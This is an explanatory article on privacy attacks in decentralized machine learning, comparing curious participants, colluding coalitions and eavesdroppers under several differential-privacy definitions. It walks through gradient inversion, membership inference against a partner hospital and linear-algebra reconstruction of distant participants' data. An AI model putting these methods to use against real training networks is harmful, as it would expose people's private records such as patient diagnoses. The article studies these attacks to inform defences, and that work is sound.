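# Curious participants and external eavesdroppers: privacy threats in decentralized learning

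## How decentralized learning works and who can watch it

Decentralized learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and do not want to hand over. Each participant, or node, is a person, device or organisation that keeps its records on its own machines, uses them to improve its own copy of the model and exchanges the result with its neighbours in a network. There is no central server, unlike in the better-known federated learning, where a coordinator receives every participant's result and sends back an average. Terminology varies. Liu, Bastianello and colleagues (2024) use "decentralized" for both arrangements and "distributed" for the serverless one in *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning*, while papers on privacy attacks mostly use "decentralized" only for training without a server.

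Each participant's records stay where they are, but the messages participants exchange depend on those records, so someone who reads the messages can sometimes infer the records. The reader may be another participant or an outsider, and the two have access to different information.

### One round of training

Participant i holds a model x_i(t) at round t, which is just a long list of numbers. All participants want a model with a low average loss, the loss being a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Decentralized gradient descent, which El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, describe as the most popular algorithm for this, repeats three steps:

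1. Participant i computes the gradient g_i(t), the direction in which the loss on its own records rises fastest, and moves the model a little way against it: x_i(t+1/2) = x_i(t) − η g_i(t). The number η is the learning rate.
2. It sends x_i(t+1/2) to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It replaces its model with a weighted average of what it now has: x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(t+1/2).

The weights form the mixing matrix W. The entry W_ij is the weight that participant i gives to participant j's model, and it is zero if the two are not connected. No entry is negative, and every row and column sums to one. Each new model is therefore a weighted average of existing models, and mixing doesn't change the average over the whole network, because the columns sum to one.

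Without the gradients, decentralized learning reduces to gossip averaging, x(t+1) = W x(t), which lets a network compute a mean without anyone collecting the values. Suppose three hospitals are connected in a row, A–B–C, with no link between A and C, and start with the values 3, 6 and 12. In each round, A and C each keep two thirds of their own value and take one third of B's, while B weights all three equally. The values are 4, 7 and 10 after one round and 5, 7 and 9 after two, and they converge to the true mean of 7. After the first round, the error shrinks by a third each round. The rate depends on the spectral gap of W, the distance between its largest eigenvalue (always 1) and the next largest in absolute value. After two rounds, A's value depends on C's starting value, although the two have never exchanged a message.

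Real systems vary the schedule. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (Touat, Nicolas and colleagues, 2024) studies a form of gossip learning in which participants wake up independently and send their current model to one random neighbour. The neighbour averages it with its own model before taking a local training step. Neighbours may also change during the run. In every version, participants send models trained on private records over the network.

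### Why an update is sensitive

The message x_i(t+1/2) differs from x_i(t) by −η g_i(t). Anyone who knows the model a participant started from can therefore subtract it from the message, divide by −η and obtain the gradient. This is easy in the first round, because participants commonly start from one shared model. A gradient can contain a nearly intact copy of the record that produced it.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that recovers training records from a gradient. A neuron in the first layer of a network computes w·x + b from a record x and passes the result on if it is positive. If only one record in the batch activates the neuron, the gradient for the weights w is c·x and the gradient for the bias b is c, where c is an unknown number. Dividing the first gradient by the second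 gives x. In a larger batch, most neurons mix several records, but a few respond to only one. The attack recovers those records and subtracts their share from the gradient, which leaves other neurons with only one record to recover. From one update of an untampered model, it recovered 94–100% of ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128, and a complete batch of 64 tabular records. The tests favored the attacker by using a two-layer fully connected network with fresh random weights and a single gradient step.

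Gradient inversion means reconstructing training examples from the update computed on them. In the older method, the attacker guesses a record, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to large batches, leakage that builds up over many rounds, and language models.

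Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to working systems. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) ran the search against modern image models under conditions that favoured the attacker (one image per update, with its label known). They tried five architectures at full ImageNet size and recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one. They conclude that such reconstruction "appears improbable" in modern, performance-optimised configurations. But they excluded attackers with a learned model of what the data look like, and they set aside closed-form attacks because these typically need a server that tampers with the model. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi is closed-form and, in its passive version, needs no tampering. It requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer, so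 vulnerability seems to depend heavily on architecture. A small network trained on a table of patient records is probably more vulnerable than a large image model, though Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold outside vision.

Membership inference only tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. This can still be damaging if everyone in the data has the same illness, because confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models usually fit the records they trained on better than unseen ones, so an unusually low loss or a confident prediction suggests that a record was in the training data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) reports results from a red-team exercise run by NIST, the US standards agency, in which four clients trained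 on soybean genomes. The attacker had to identify which client, if any, had used each of 73 records. Against unprotected models, the attack was right 53% of the time, compared with about 26% for guessing. The attacker played a server colluding with one of the clients, and the models had overfitted badly, with very few records and 125,767 gene variants in each.

Touat and colleagues measured the same attack against every participant's model in serverless training. They found that the attack works less well when the network mixes better, for instance when participants have more neighbours or when the neighbours in a sparse network keep changing. Their attacker sees all the models and sets its decision threshold with the victim's own data, so the figures are closer to an upper bound than to what one participant could achieve.

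### A curious hospital, a coalition and an outsider

In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They asked the national data protection authority, IMY, whether this would disclose one provider's patient data to the other. A central server combined the two models, and the trial used no real patient data. IMY's *English Summary* says the training counted as disclosure because either party could obtain personal data from the other, though doing so would be "cumbersome".

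The full report, IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes how a curious hospital could identify the other hospital's patients. It feeds its own patients and some invented ones into the finished model and records the predictions. It uses these to train a second model to tell who was in the training data. It then tests other plausible patients, such as a 67-year-old woman with blood type AB. Anyone flagged as being in the training data who isn't its own patient was probably a heart-failure patient at the other hospital. The providers estimated that this would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. The attack works only if the two patient populations overlap, and it requires only the trained model and the attacker's own data, not intercepted updates. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended after the review.

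Suppose that five hospitals do the same without a server, each linked to two others. One of them may be a curious participant, which runs the protocol exactly as agreed but keeps every message it receives and tries to infer other hospitals' records from those messages. Such a participant is also called "honest-but-curious", "semi-honest" or "passive". Several curious hospitals may form a coalition and pool everything they know. El Mrini and colleagues assume that members of a coalition share all their knowledge, even if the network doesn't link them. This is sensible, since two hospitals can communicate by other means.

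An eavesdropper is an outsider who reads messages on the network, perhaps at an internet provider or through a compromised router. Eavesdroppers take no part in the training, have no patients in the data and hold none of the secrets that the hospitals share.

An eavesdropper who taps every link sees more messages than a curious hospital that sees only its own links, but the hospital also has its own data and secrets to work with. *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) ranks the eavesdropper as the weaker of the two, but it assumes that curious participants can also read every message in the network.

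Both observers are non-malicious in the technical sense that they do not interfere with the training, whatever their motives. This excludes the sabotage that Liu and colleagues treat as a separate class of attack: poisoned data, poisoned updates, and free-riding, where a participant uploads random updates and collects the finished model. It also excludes participants who send false messages to draw out more of other people's data, and outsiders who alter or inject traffic.

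A passive attacker such as the curious hospital is hard to catch because it sends correct messages and does its analysis afterwards on its own computers. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) tests an audit in which a trusted server sends every client a secret test batch each round and asks for a fingerprint of the resulting gradient. The audit caught clients who had altered the model in both kinds of active attack tested, with no false alarms. The only clue to a passive attacker was extra computing time, which was unreliable. Comparing clients with one another raised false alarms on realistically uneven connections, and the setting without false alarms missed the attacker. An attacker can also avoid this check by doing the analysis offline later. Serverless training has no trusted server to run such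 an audit, and an eavesdropper who only copies traffic does not answer audits. Protection therefore has to limit what can be learned from the messages.

### Differential privacy

The usual yardstick for such a limit is differential privacy (DP). Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let A be everything the observer sees when the participants run the training, which involves some randomness. The training satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible observations,

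Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε is small and δ is tiny, any one record has little effect on what the observer is likely to see. This limits membership inference. Let S be the set of observations for which an attacker would answer "yes, this record was used". By the inequality, the share of true members the attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this limit is about 2.7%.

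Large values of ε give much weaker formal guarantees. The factor e^ε is about 22,000 at ε = 10 and has 87 digits at ε = 200. Yet in Bertoli's test, the attack's success rate fell from 53% to 38% at ε = 200 and to 25%, no better than guessing, at ε = 10, where simulated training also failed to produce a usable model. These results are compatible with the weak guarantees because DP limits how well any possible attack can do, while the test measured one attack on one small dataset.

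To achieve DP in the training round, a participant changes the gradient before the local step. First it clips it: Clip(g; C) = min{1, C/‖g‖} · g, which leaves short gradients alone and shrinks longer ones to length C. If the gradient comes from a single record, swapping that record for another can now move the result by at most 2C, however odd the record. Then the participant adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently to every coordinate. This second step is the Gaussian mechanism:

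g̃_i(t) = Clip(g_i(t); C) + N(0, σ²I).

The noise has to be large relative to 2C. For a single release with ε below 1, the textbook choice is σ = 2C·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, so halving ε doubles the noise. The averaging that follows causes no further privacy loss because it doesn't use the records again, but each new round does, so the losses add up over the run.

The symbol A in the definition stands for what the observer sees, so the same training run can satisfy the inequality for one observer and violate it for another. Local DP and central DP are the two extremes. Local DP assumes that a participant trusts nobody, and that the observer sees every message between participants and knows every secret except the protected participant's own randomness. Each participant must then add enough noise to hide its data in every message it sends, which reduces accuracy considerably. Central DP protects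 only the final model, as if a trusted party had gathered the data, trained the model and published the result. That would protect against the attack IMY described, which requires only the finished model and the attacker's own patients. It would not protect against a hospital that keeps its neighbours' updates or an outsider who copies them in transit, because both read the messages before the final model exists.

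## What each observer knows

In practice, most observers of a serverless network see more than central DP assumes and less than local DP assumes. To determine where an observer falls in this range, we list its view: the messages it has read, any data, noise and secrets of its own, and what it knows about the network.

An eavesdropper sees at most the transcript, which is all the messages participants send each other during a run. It sees less if it taps only some links or can't decrypt what it copies, and it never sees the participants' secrets. A curious participant sees only the messages on its own links, but it can always read them because it holds the keys. It also knows its own records and gradients, the noise it added, and any random seeds it shares with neighbours. A seed is a short number from which two computers can generate the same stream of random numbers. A coalition knows everything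 that any of its members knows.

### Views as linear equations

Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, write all of these views in the same form:

O = AG + BZ.

O lists everything the observer has read, G stacks the gradients of all participants in all rounds, and Z stacks all the random noise. A and B are matrices of fixed coefficients (this A is not the A in the definition of DP). The form fits any algorithm whose messages are sums of gradients and noise with fixed weights, including decentralized gradient descent, because its participants only add and average.

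Two rounds are enough to show where the coefficients come from. Suppose that every model starts at zero, and leave out the factor −η, which every observer knows. If g(t) and z(t) list the participants' gradients and noise in round t, the messages are

m(1) = g(1) + z(1)

m(2) = W(g(1) + z(1)) + g(2) + z(2).

Before taking the next step, participants average the messages they received, so messages in the second round also contain information from the first. For an observer who reads every message, A and B are the same table, with a row for each message and a column for each participant in each round.

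Other views leave out the rows for messages that the observer did not read. If the observer knows a gradient, it can subtract that gradient's share from every message, so the corresponding column of A becomes zero. If it knows a noise term, the corresponding column of B becomes zero in the same way. A zero column in A removes data that the observer already had, whereas a zero column in B removes noise that may have been protecting somebody else.

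Bellet and colleagues' guarantee requires a matrix C such that A = BC. No such matrix exists if the observer can combine its messages so that all the noise cancels but some gradient remains. The observer then has an exact equation about other people's data, and DP fails. Otherwise, the strength of the guarantee depends on how much noise remains in the directions the observer can see. Bellet and colleagues construct the matrices for the main algorithms in the literature, under local DP and two weaker definitions described below.

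Real gradients depend on the model that earlier messages produced, so they are not fixed in advance. Bellet and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds in this case. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2025) builds on that theorem but applies it only when the gradients depend solely on the data and the messages that the observer has seen. This condition holds for an observer who reads the whole transcript and knows W, because that observer can work out every participant's current model. It generally fails for a curious participant, whose neighbours train on models that contain messages it never saw. Koskela and Kulkarni therefore place ordinary training outside their formal guarantee for partial views. On their reading, guarantees against partial views are better supported for plain averaging than for training.

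### A ring of five

In a ring of five participants, numbered 1 to 5 in order, each broadcasts one value per round to its two neighbours. Participant 1 receives the values of participants 2 and 5 and knows its own, so it knows three of the five values in each round.

Now let each pair of neighbours share a secret random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Allouah and colleagues use pairwise noise of this kind in their DECOR algorithm. In the first round, participant 2 sends

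m₂ = g₂ + u₂ + s₂₃ − s₁₂,

where u₂ is its own independent noise and s₁₂ and s₂₃ are the secrets on its two links. Participant 1 knows s₁₂ and adds it back, which leaves g₂ + u₂ + s₂₃. An eavesdropper can't do this.

DP varies only one participant's data at a time, so only noise hides the protected value from the observer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise that remains after the observer subtracts what it knows. Participant j then has the same protection as if it had added a single noise term of variance 1/[Σ⁻¹]ⱼⱼ to its value. The table gives this effective variance for the first round, when every u and every s has variance 1. A larger effective variance means better protection.

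| Observer | Values it reads | Link secrets hidden from it | Effective noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropper on every link | all five | all five | 2.2 for everyone |
| Participant 1, own links only | 5, 1 and 2 | 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 2 for participants 2 and 5; reads nothing from 3 and 4 |
| Participant 1, also tapping every other link | all five | 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 1.6 for participants 2 and 5; 2.1 for 3 and 4 |
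| Participants 1 and 3 together | all five | 4–5 | 1 for participant 2; 1.5 for 4 and 5 |
| Four participants against the fifth | all five | none | 1 |

In the first two rows, neither observer's view contains the other's. Participant 1 knows a little more about participant 2 than the eavesdropper does, because it can remove one of the secrets. But it knows nothing yet about participants 3 and 4, whose values the eavesdropper has read.

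Participants 1 and 3 are not neighbours, but as a coalition they read all five values and know every secret except the one between 4 and 5. Participant 2 shares secrets only with them, so its only protection against the coalition is its own noise u₂. Larger link secrets would not change that, but they would help against the eavesdropper, up to an effective variance of 5, because all the link secrets cancel when the eavesdropper adds up the five values. Participants 4 and 5 are better protected than participant 2 because the secret they share still hides each of their values individually. That secret cancels in their sum, so the coalition learns g₄ + g₅ with only their independent noise added.

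Over successive rounds, participant 1 receives information about participants it isn't linked to. With weights of one third, the second value that participant 2 sends contains a third of participant 3's first value, and the third contains a ninth of participant 4's first value. Each round gives participant 1 new equations, which it can try to solve for those participants' data.

### When a coalition knows all that an eavesdropper knows

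*Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025) specifies which messages a coalition reads when participants broadcast. The coalition reads participant i's message in a given round if i is a member or sends to at least one member. If every participant is a member or a neighbour of one, the coalition has the whole transcript. The eavesdropper has only the transcript and perhaps some knowledge of the network. A coalition with the whole transcript also has its own data, noise and secrets, so it knows at least as much as the eavesdropper, provided it knows the network equally well.

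The number of colluders needed to cover the network depends on its structure. A colluder with k neighbours covers at most k + 1 participants, so if nobody has more than k neighbours, a network of n participants needs at least n/(k + 1) colluders. A ring of 100 needs at least 34. In a fully connected network, any single participant is enough, and in a star, the central participant is enough. The colluders' positions also matter. In the ring of five, participants 1 and 2 are neighbours and together still miss participant 4's value. If neighbours change during the run, the coalition has to cover the network in every round.

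The rule also depends on participants sending the same message to all their neighbours. Bellet and colleagues assume this in their basic setting. They drop the assumption in the general setting to include Zip-DL, an algorithm in which a participant adds different but correlated noise to each outgoing message. With Zip-DL, the ring of five carries ten messages per round instead of five values. Participants 1 and 3 send or receive eight of them and miss the two that pass between 4 and 5. A coalition needs a member at one end of every link to read everything, which takes three participants instead of two.

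An eavesdropper can also be more dangerous than a curious participant when a participant sends different messages to different neighbours. Suppose participant 4 sends g₄ + r to participant 3 and g₄ − r to participant 5, where r is a large random number. Each neighbour alone sees a heavily masked value, but an eavesdropper on both links can average the two and recover g₄ exactly. Participants 3 and 5 could do the same if they colluded. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (Rodio, Chen and Larsson, 2025) describes noise that sums to zero, as it does here, as well suited to protecting against curious neighbours but "ineffective against external eavesdroppers".

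### Guarantees that name their observer

Several definitions of privacy write the observer into the guarantee. Allouah and colleagues' version is secret-based local DP (SecLDP). Its observer reads the whole transcript but lacks a stated set S of shared secrets. An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ, S)-SecLDP if its transcript satisfies the (ε, δ)-DP inequality for an observer who knows every shared secret outside S. The smaller S is, the stronger the observer. Allouah and colleagues use this to rank four adversaries, from weakest to strongest:

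1. **An external eavesdropper** knows none of the secrets. In the ring of five, S contains all five.
2. **A curious participant acting alone** knows the secrets on its own links, so three remain hidden.
3. **A coalition of q participants** knows every secret that any member holds. The guarantee has to hold for every possible group of that size. For q = 2 the worst case is a pair like 1 and 3, from whom only one secret is hidden.
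4. **Full collusion** means that everyone else may turn against one participant. S is empty, and SecLDP becomes local DP.

All four adversaries read every message and differ only in the secrets they know, so a guarantee against any of them also covers the weaker ones. Giving them all the messages is convenient for proofs, but it strengthens the second adversary. In the ring of five, the extra messages lower participant 2's effective noise against participant 1 from 2 to 1.6.

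Papers use the name SecLDP with different assumptions about which messages the observer reads. Bellet and colleagues count only the messages that the attackers receive when they analyse DECOR under SecLDP. For a single curious participant in the ring, their version corresponds to the second row of the table, and Allouah and colleagues' version corresponds to the third.

Rodio and colleagues describe a similar range of adversaries with two numbers, the largest coalition size q and the number m of independent seeds that produce the shared noise. A coalition knows a seed if any member holds it. If the eavesdropper is the only threat (q = 0), one seed known to all participants is enough (m = 1), as in their main algorithm. Against a participant, the shared noise in this design gives no protection because every participant can regenerate it, so only the small independent noise remains. At the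 other extreme, q = n − 1 with a separate seed for each of the n participants gives local DP.

Sabater and colleagues define privacy separately for each threat in their analysis of INCA, a protocol for private averaging in which each participant adds noise and later removes it. They assume that links are encrypted but that an attacker may break some of them. Eavesdrop DP is DP against an observer who knows who sent a message to whom in every round and has read a stated subset of the messages. Collusion DP replaces that subset with all messages to or from a stated set of corrupted participants, and protects the data of the honest ones. Anyone claiming either guarantee must therefore specify which messages the observer has read or which participants are corrupted. In INCA, both observers also see every participant's last message from the mixing phase, because the protocol then averages those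 messages in the open.

If the stated subset is the whole transcript, Eavesdrop DP is equivalent to local DP. An eavesdropper who reads every message is therefore the strongest possible observer for Sabater and colleagues but the weakest of four for Allouah and colleagues, because their protocols differ. INCA has no shared secrets, so another participant can't know anything that this eavesdropper can't.

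Network DP protects against a participant who sees only the messages that it sends and receives. In Bellet and colleagues' construction, the view consists of the messages a participant receives, its own gradients and its own noise, and it extends to a set of attackers in the same way. They leave out the messages it sends because it could compute them from the rest. A distant participant receives a more diluted version of someone's data than a neighbour does, so Bellet and colleagues compute the guarantee separately for each pair. Sabater and colleagues object that this pairwise version averages over all the places where the attacker might be, while Collusion DP has to hold for the worst place. The average can hide weak protection against an attacker who is an immediate neighbour.

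Allouah and colleagues call SecLDP and network DP "orthogonal" in general, since SecLDP hides secrets from an observer who reads every message, while network DP hides most of the messages. They consider SecLDP the stronger guarantee when the observer is a curious participant. This is true in their version because their curious participant has everything that the network DP observer has, plus the rest of the transcript. A SecLDP guarantee against the eavesdropper alone doesn't imply a network DP guarantee, since the network DP observer may hold secrets that the eavesdropper lacks.

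### Which threat is stronger

Allouah and colleagues assume that an eavesdropper knows less than a curious participant. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Push-sum Average Consensus via State Decomposition*, assume that it knows more. They study push-sum, a form of gossip averaging for networks with one-way links. Each round, every participant picks new random weights and sends each neighbour its value multiplied by a weight. Their eavesdropper intercepts every message and knows the network and all the weights between participants. Their curious participant knows only its own state, its outgoing weights and the weighted values sent to it, though it may collude with others.

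These rankings don't really conflict, because each follows from its own definitions. Chen and colleagues compare an outsider who reads everything with an insider who reads a few links, in a protocol without shared secrets. Allouah and colleagues let the insider read everything too, and give it secrets. Little follows from either ranking about a curious hospital that holds secrets but reads only its own links, since its view only partly overlaps with the eavesdropper's.

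Chen and colleagues prove that a coalition containing all of a participant's neighbours can eventually recover that participant's starting value. The coalition adds up everything that flows into and out of the target and combines the total with the final average. An eavesdropper who intercepts all messages has every number in that calculation and could do the same. Chen and colleagues also prove that their protocol preserves privacy against the eavesdropper, but this theorem covers only an eavesdropper who uses one particular method of estimation. The coalition seems stronger here only because the theorem restricts what the eavesdropper may compute.

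*On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) allows all participants to be curious and collude, calls this "equivalent" to the presence of an eavesdropper, and concludes that its algorithm handles both threats. The two are equivalent for this algorithm. Each honest participant adds independent noise to its model and sends the result to all its neighbours. An eavesdropper who reads every message and knows how participants combine them can compute the model from which the target took its latest step. Subtracting that model from the target's message leaves the target's gradient step plus fresh noise. If all the other participants collude, they can compute the same quantity. They also know their own noise, but it is independent of the target's and so doesn't help them remove it.

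The equivalence therefore holds only if participants share no secrets, the eavesdropper can read the whole transcript, and the starting models and mixing rule are public. Shared secrets break it, as shown by the effective variances of 2.2 and 1 in the first and last rows of the ring table. Encryption also breaks it, because colluding participants can still read what their target sends them but the eavesdropper can't.

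*Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (Jalil Piran, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also merges the observers, but with less justification. Participants pass one model around a ring, and each updates it and adds only enough noise to top up what earlier participants added. The threat model has a single adversary who sees every transmitted model and may be either a curious participant or a passive observer of the channel. It excludes collusion.

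But a curious participant knows the noise it contributed and can subtract it from later models, which leaves less noise than the top-up calculation assumed. In the equation, this sets a column of B to zero. An outsider who sees every transmitted model can also remove noise. Subtracting one model from the next cancels the noise that both contain, leaving one participant's update and only the noise that participant added. The differential privacy guarantee for each model on its own therefore does not, in general, hold against someone who sees them all, contrary to what Jalil Piran and colleagues argue.

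Koskela and Kulkarni test their method against DECOR at equal ε and δ, but the two guarantees cover different observers. Theirs is for someone who watches a single participant's values from outside, while DECOR's is for an eavesdropper on every link. They acknowledge that DECOR protects against the stronger adversary and that the eavesdropper's view includes their single-participant view. This is true as long as the observer is an outsider. A participant also knows its own noise and the secrets on its links, so a guarantee against it has to come from the second level of Allouah and colleagues' hierarchy. Koskela and Kulkarni's equations can account for such side information by deleting the columns for the noise that a coalition knows, but their main results don't use this option.

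### What the observer knows about the network

A message is of limited use to an observer who doesn't know how it was computed. To isolate participant 2's second gradient in the ring, the observer has to subtract the average that participant 2 had just formed, which requires knowing whose values went into the average and with what weights. The definitions make different assumptions about how much of this the observer knows.

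| Observer | Messages it reads | Private information it has | What it knows about the network and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local DP | whole transcript | everything except the target's own randomness | all of it |
| SecLDP (Allouah and colleagues) | whole transcript | all shared secrets outside S | all of it; only the secrets are hidden |
| Eavesdrop DP (Sabater and colleagues) | a stated subset | none | who sent to whom, the weights, and who dropped out |
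| Collusion DP (Sabater and colleagues) | all messages to or from members | members' data and noise | the same |
| Network DP | messages on its own links | its own gradients and noise | only its own exchanges, or all of W in Bellet and colleagues' calculation |
| Outside view of one participant (Koskela and Kulkarni) | that participant's values | none | all of W, which must be symmetric and stay the same throughout |
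| Push-sum eavesdropper (Chen and colleagues) | whole transcript | none | every link and every weight between participants |

Sabater and colleagues point out that network DP, as first proposed, assumes the observer does not know who else is communicating with whom. They consider this assumption risky because knowledge of the exchanges can be enough to break privacy completely, and an attacker can get it by tracking network traffic or corrupting participants. Bellet and colleagues' calculations avoid the problem by building W, which may change from round to round, into A and B. The resulting guarantee holds whether or not the observer knows W.

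The weights are seldom much of a secret. In their experiments, both Allouah and colleagues and Rodio and colleagues set them by a standard rule based on how many neighbours a participant has, so anyone with a map of the network can work them out. Rodio and colleagues' method also requires W to be shared, because the best way to correlate the noise depends on it. Either one participant who knows W computes the noise pattern for everyone, or all participants first agree on W and compute the pattern themselves.

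Push-sum is different because each participant chooses its own random weights. A curious neighbour receives the product of a value and a weight and can't separate the two. Chen and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper also knows the weights, and they note that an earlier scheme they build on assumed an eavesdropper without full information about the network. Their case for ranking the eavesdropper first therefore rests partly on the assumption that it knows the weights, as well as on the number of links it taps.

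## How participants reconstruct data from the messages they receive

If nobody adds noise, a curious participant in gossip averaging can often calculate the exact starting values of participants it has no link to. In the ring of five, participant 2's second message is the average of the starting values of participants 1, 2 and 3. Participant 1 already knows the first two, so it can solve for the third. It can calculate participant 4's value from participant 5's second message in the same way, so it has everyone's data after two rounds.

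El Mrini and colleagues developed this idea into a general attack, which they believe is the first to reconstruct data from participants who aren't the attacker's neighbours. They wanted to test the common belief that distant participants are safe because their values mix with many others before reaching the attacker.

### Each message is an equation

In the earlier example of three hospitals in a row, suppose hospitals 0, 1 and 2 start with the values 3, 6 and 12, and hospital 0 is the attacker. It is linked only to hospital 1, which gives each of the three values a weight of one third. Hospital 1 first sends its starting value, 6, and then the average, (3 + 6 + 12)/3 = 7. Hospital 0 multiplies the average by three and subtracts the two values it knows, which gives 21 − 3 − 6 = 12. This is the exact starting value of hospital 2, which has never sent hospital 0 a message.

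The same calculation works on larger networks. After t rounds of averaging, the participants hold the values Wᵗx, where x lists the starting values. A message from neighbour v at that point equals Σ_j (Wᵗ)_vj x_j. An attacker who knows W can compute all the coefficients, so only the starting values are unknown. El Mrini and colleagues collect the coefficients in a knowledge matrix K, with one row for each attacker's own value and one for each message received. If y lists the corresponding numbers, then Kx = y. Hospital 0 has three rows after two messages:

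| What hospital 0 knows | Coefficient of x₀ | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Number in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| First message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Second message | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7 |

The attacker then applies row reduction, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations. It multiplies rows by constants and subtracts them from each other until, where possible, a row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Such a row gives one participant's value exactly. Here, hospital 0 subtracts a third of each of the first two rows from the last and multiplies the result by three, which leaves the coefficients 0, 0, 1 and the number 12.

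Sometimes the attacker can recover only the sum of several participants' values. Suppose hospital 1 has one more neighbour, hospital 3, which starts with 7, and hospitals 2 and 3 are linked only to hospital 1. With weights of one quarter, hospital 1 sends 6 and then (3 + 6 + 12 + 7)/4 = 7. The attacker, hospital 0, calculates 28 − 3 − 6 = 19, which is the total for hospitals 2 and 3. If those two hospitals use the same weights, no later message will separate their values, because both enter every message with equal coefficients. Row reduction ends with the coefficients 0, 0, 1, 1 and the number 19. The sum can still be sensitive, for instance if the attacker can already estimate one of the two values.

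Only the last step of the attack requires the data. K depends on the weights, the number of rounds and the attackers' positions, so anyone who knows these can work out which participants are at risk before the run begins. El Mrini and colleagues suggest using K to audit a planned network. It is harder to tell who is at risk from the shape of the network alone. In one of their examples, adding one participant to a network of four lets the attacker reconstruct everyone's data, but adding another can sharply reduce the share of participants whose data it can reconstruct.

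Running the protocol for longer eventually stops helping the attacker, because high powers of W are combinations of lower ones, so new equations add no information. In a random network of 50 participants, El Mrini and colleagues found that the attacker could not reconstruct any further participants' data after eight rounds. Accelerated gossip, a variant that reaches the average sooner, offers no protection, since the attacker can convert its messages back into ordinary ones. The attack also works on networks that change during the run if the attacker knows the weights in each round. Such networks may be more exposed, because the attacker has more direct neighbours over time.

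### How many participants one attacker can reach

El Mrini and colleagues tested the averaging attack on random networks in which each pair of participants is linked with a fixed probability. They varied the network size, the link probability and the number of attackers (one to three), and drew 20 networks for each setting. A single attacker could typically reconstruct many values from well beyond its own neighbourhood. The share of values reconstructed rose with the number of links and attackers.

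The experiments also used real friendship networks from Facebook, each consisting of one user's friends and the links among them. These networks contain clusters of people, such as colleagues or schoolmates. In most cases, an attacker could reconstruct the data of the vast majority of people in its own cluster, and sometimes of people in other clusters too.

An attacker's number of neighbours best predicted the share of participants whose data it reconstructed. The rank correlation was 0.94, both in random networks of 50 participants and in a Facebook network where each of 148 people played the attacker in turn. Measures of the attacker's centrality in the wider network were weaker predictors, especially on Facebook, where their correlations reached about 0.65. Participants farther from the attacker were less likely to have their data reconstructed, but the correlation with distance was only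 moderate (−0.44 in the random networks and −0.51 on Facebook).

These results concern exact averaging of fixed values, where the equations hold perfectly. Training is harder to attack.

### Extending the attack to training

In training, the attacker wants to recover the gradients, which change every round. After T rounds, it has T messages from each neighbour, but each participant other than the attacker has contributed T different gradients. If even one of these participants isn't a neighbour, the attacker has more unknowns than equations.

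El Mrini and colleagues get around this by assuming that gradients change slowly. They write participant v's step in round t as

g_v(t) = g_v + N_v(t),

where g_v stays the same and N_v(t) is random variation that averages zero. (Here g includes the factor −η, so it is the step that the participant actually takes.) They concede that real training typically violates this assumption, but found that the attack tolerates small violations.

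The knowledge matrix also has to change. A constant step enters the participant's model in every round, so its coefficient is a sum of powers of W instead of a single power. The attacker's own models have also influenced the messages it receives, but it can subtract this influence because it knows which models it sent and how its neighbours weighted those models.

Suppose hospitals 0, 1 and 2 start with models at zero and take steps of 3, 6 and 12 in every round. Hospital 1 first sends 6. After averaging, its model is 7, and it takes another step of 6 and sends 13. Hospital 0 subtracts its own contribution to the average, a third of 3, from 13 and gets 12. Hospital 1's steps account for 8 of this, 6 from the new step and 2 from a third of the old one. The remaining 4 is a third of hospital 2's step, so that step is 12.

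If hospital 1's second step had been 5.7 instead of 6, hospital 0 would have calculated 11.1. Hospital 2's data reach hospital 0 scaled down to a third, so hospital 0 has to multiply by three to recover them, which also triples the error of 0.3. Small changes in a neighbour's gradient can therefore hide a distant participant's data.

More messages help to average out such errors. The attacker looks for the constant gradients that best fit all its messages, using least squares:

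ĝ = (KᵀΣ⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀΣ⁻¹ŷ.

ŷ lists the messages without the attacker's own influence, and Σ describes how the random variation spreads through them. Leaving Σ out, which gives ordinary least squares, worked about as well in the experiments. Once the attacker has an estimate of someone's gradient, it applies an existing gradient inversion method to recover the record.

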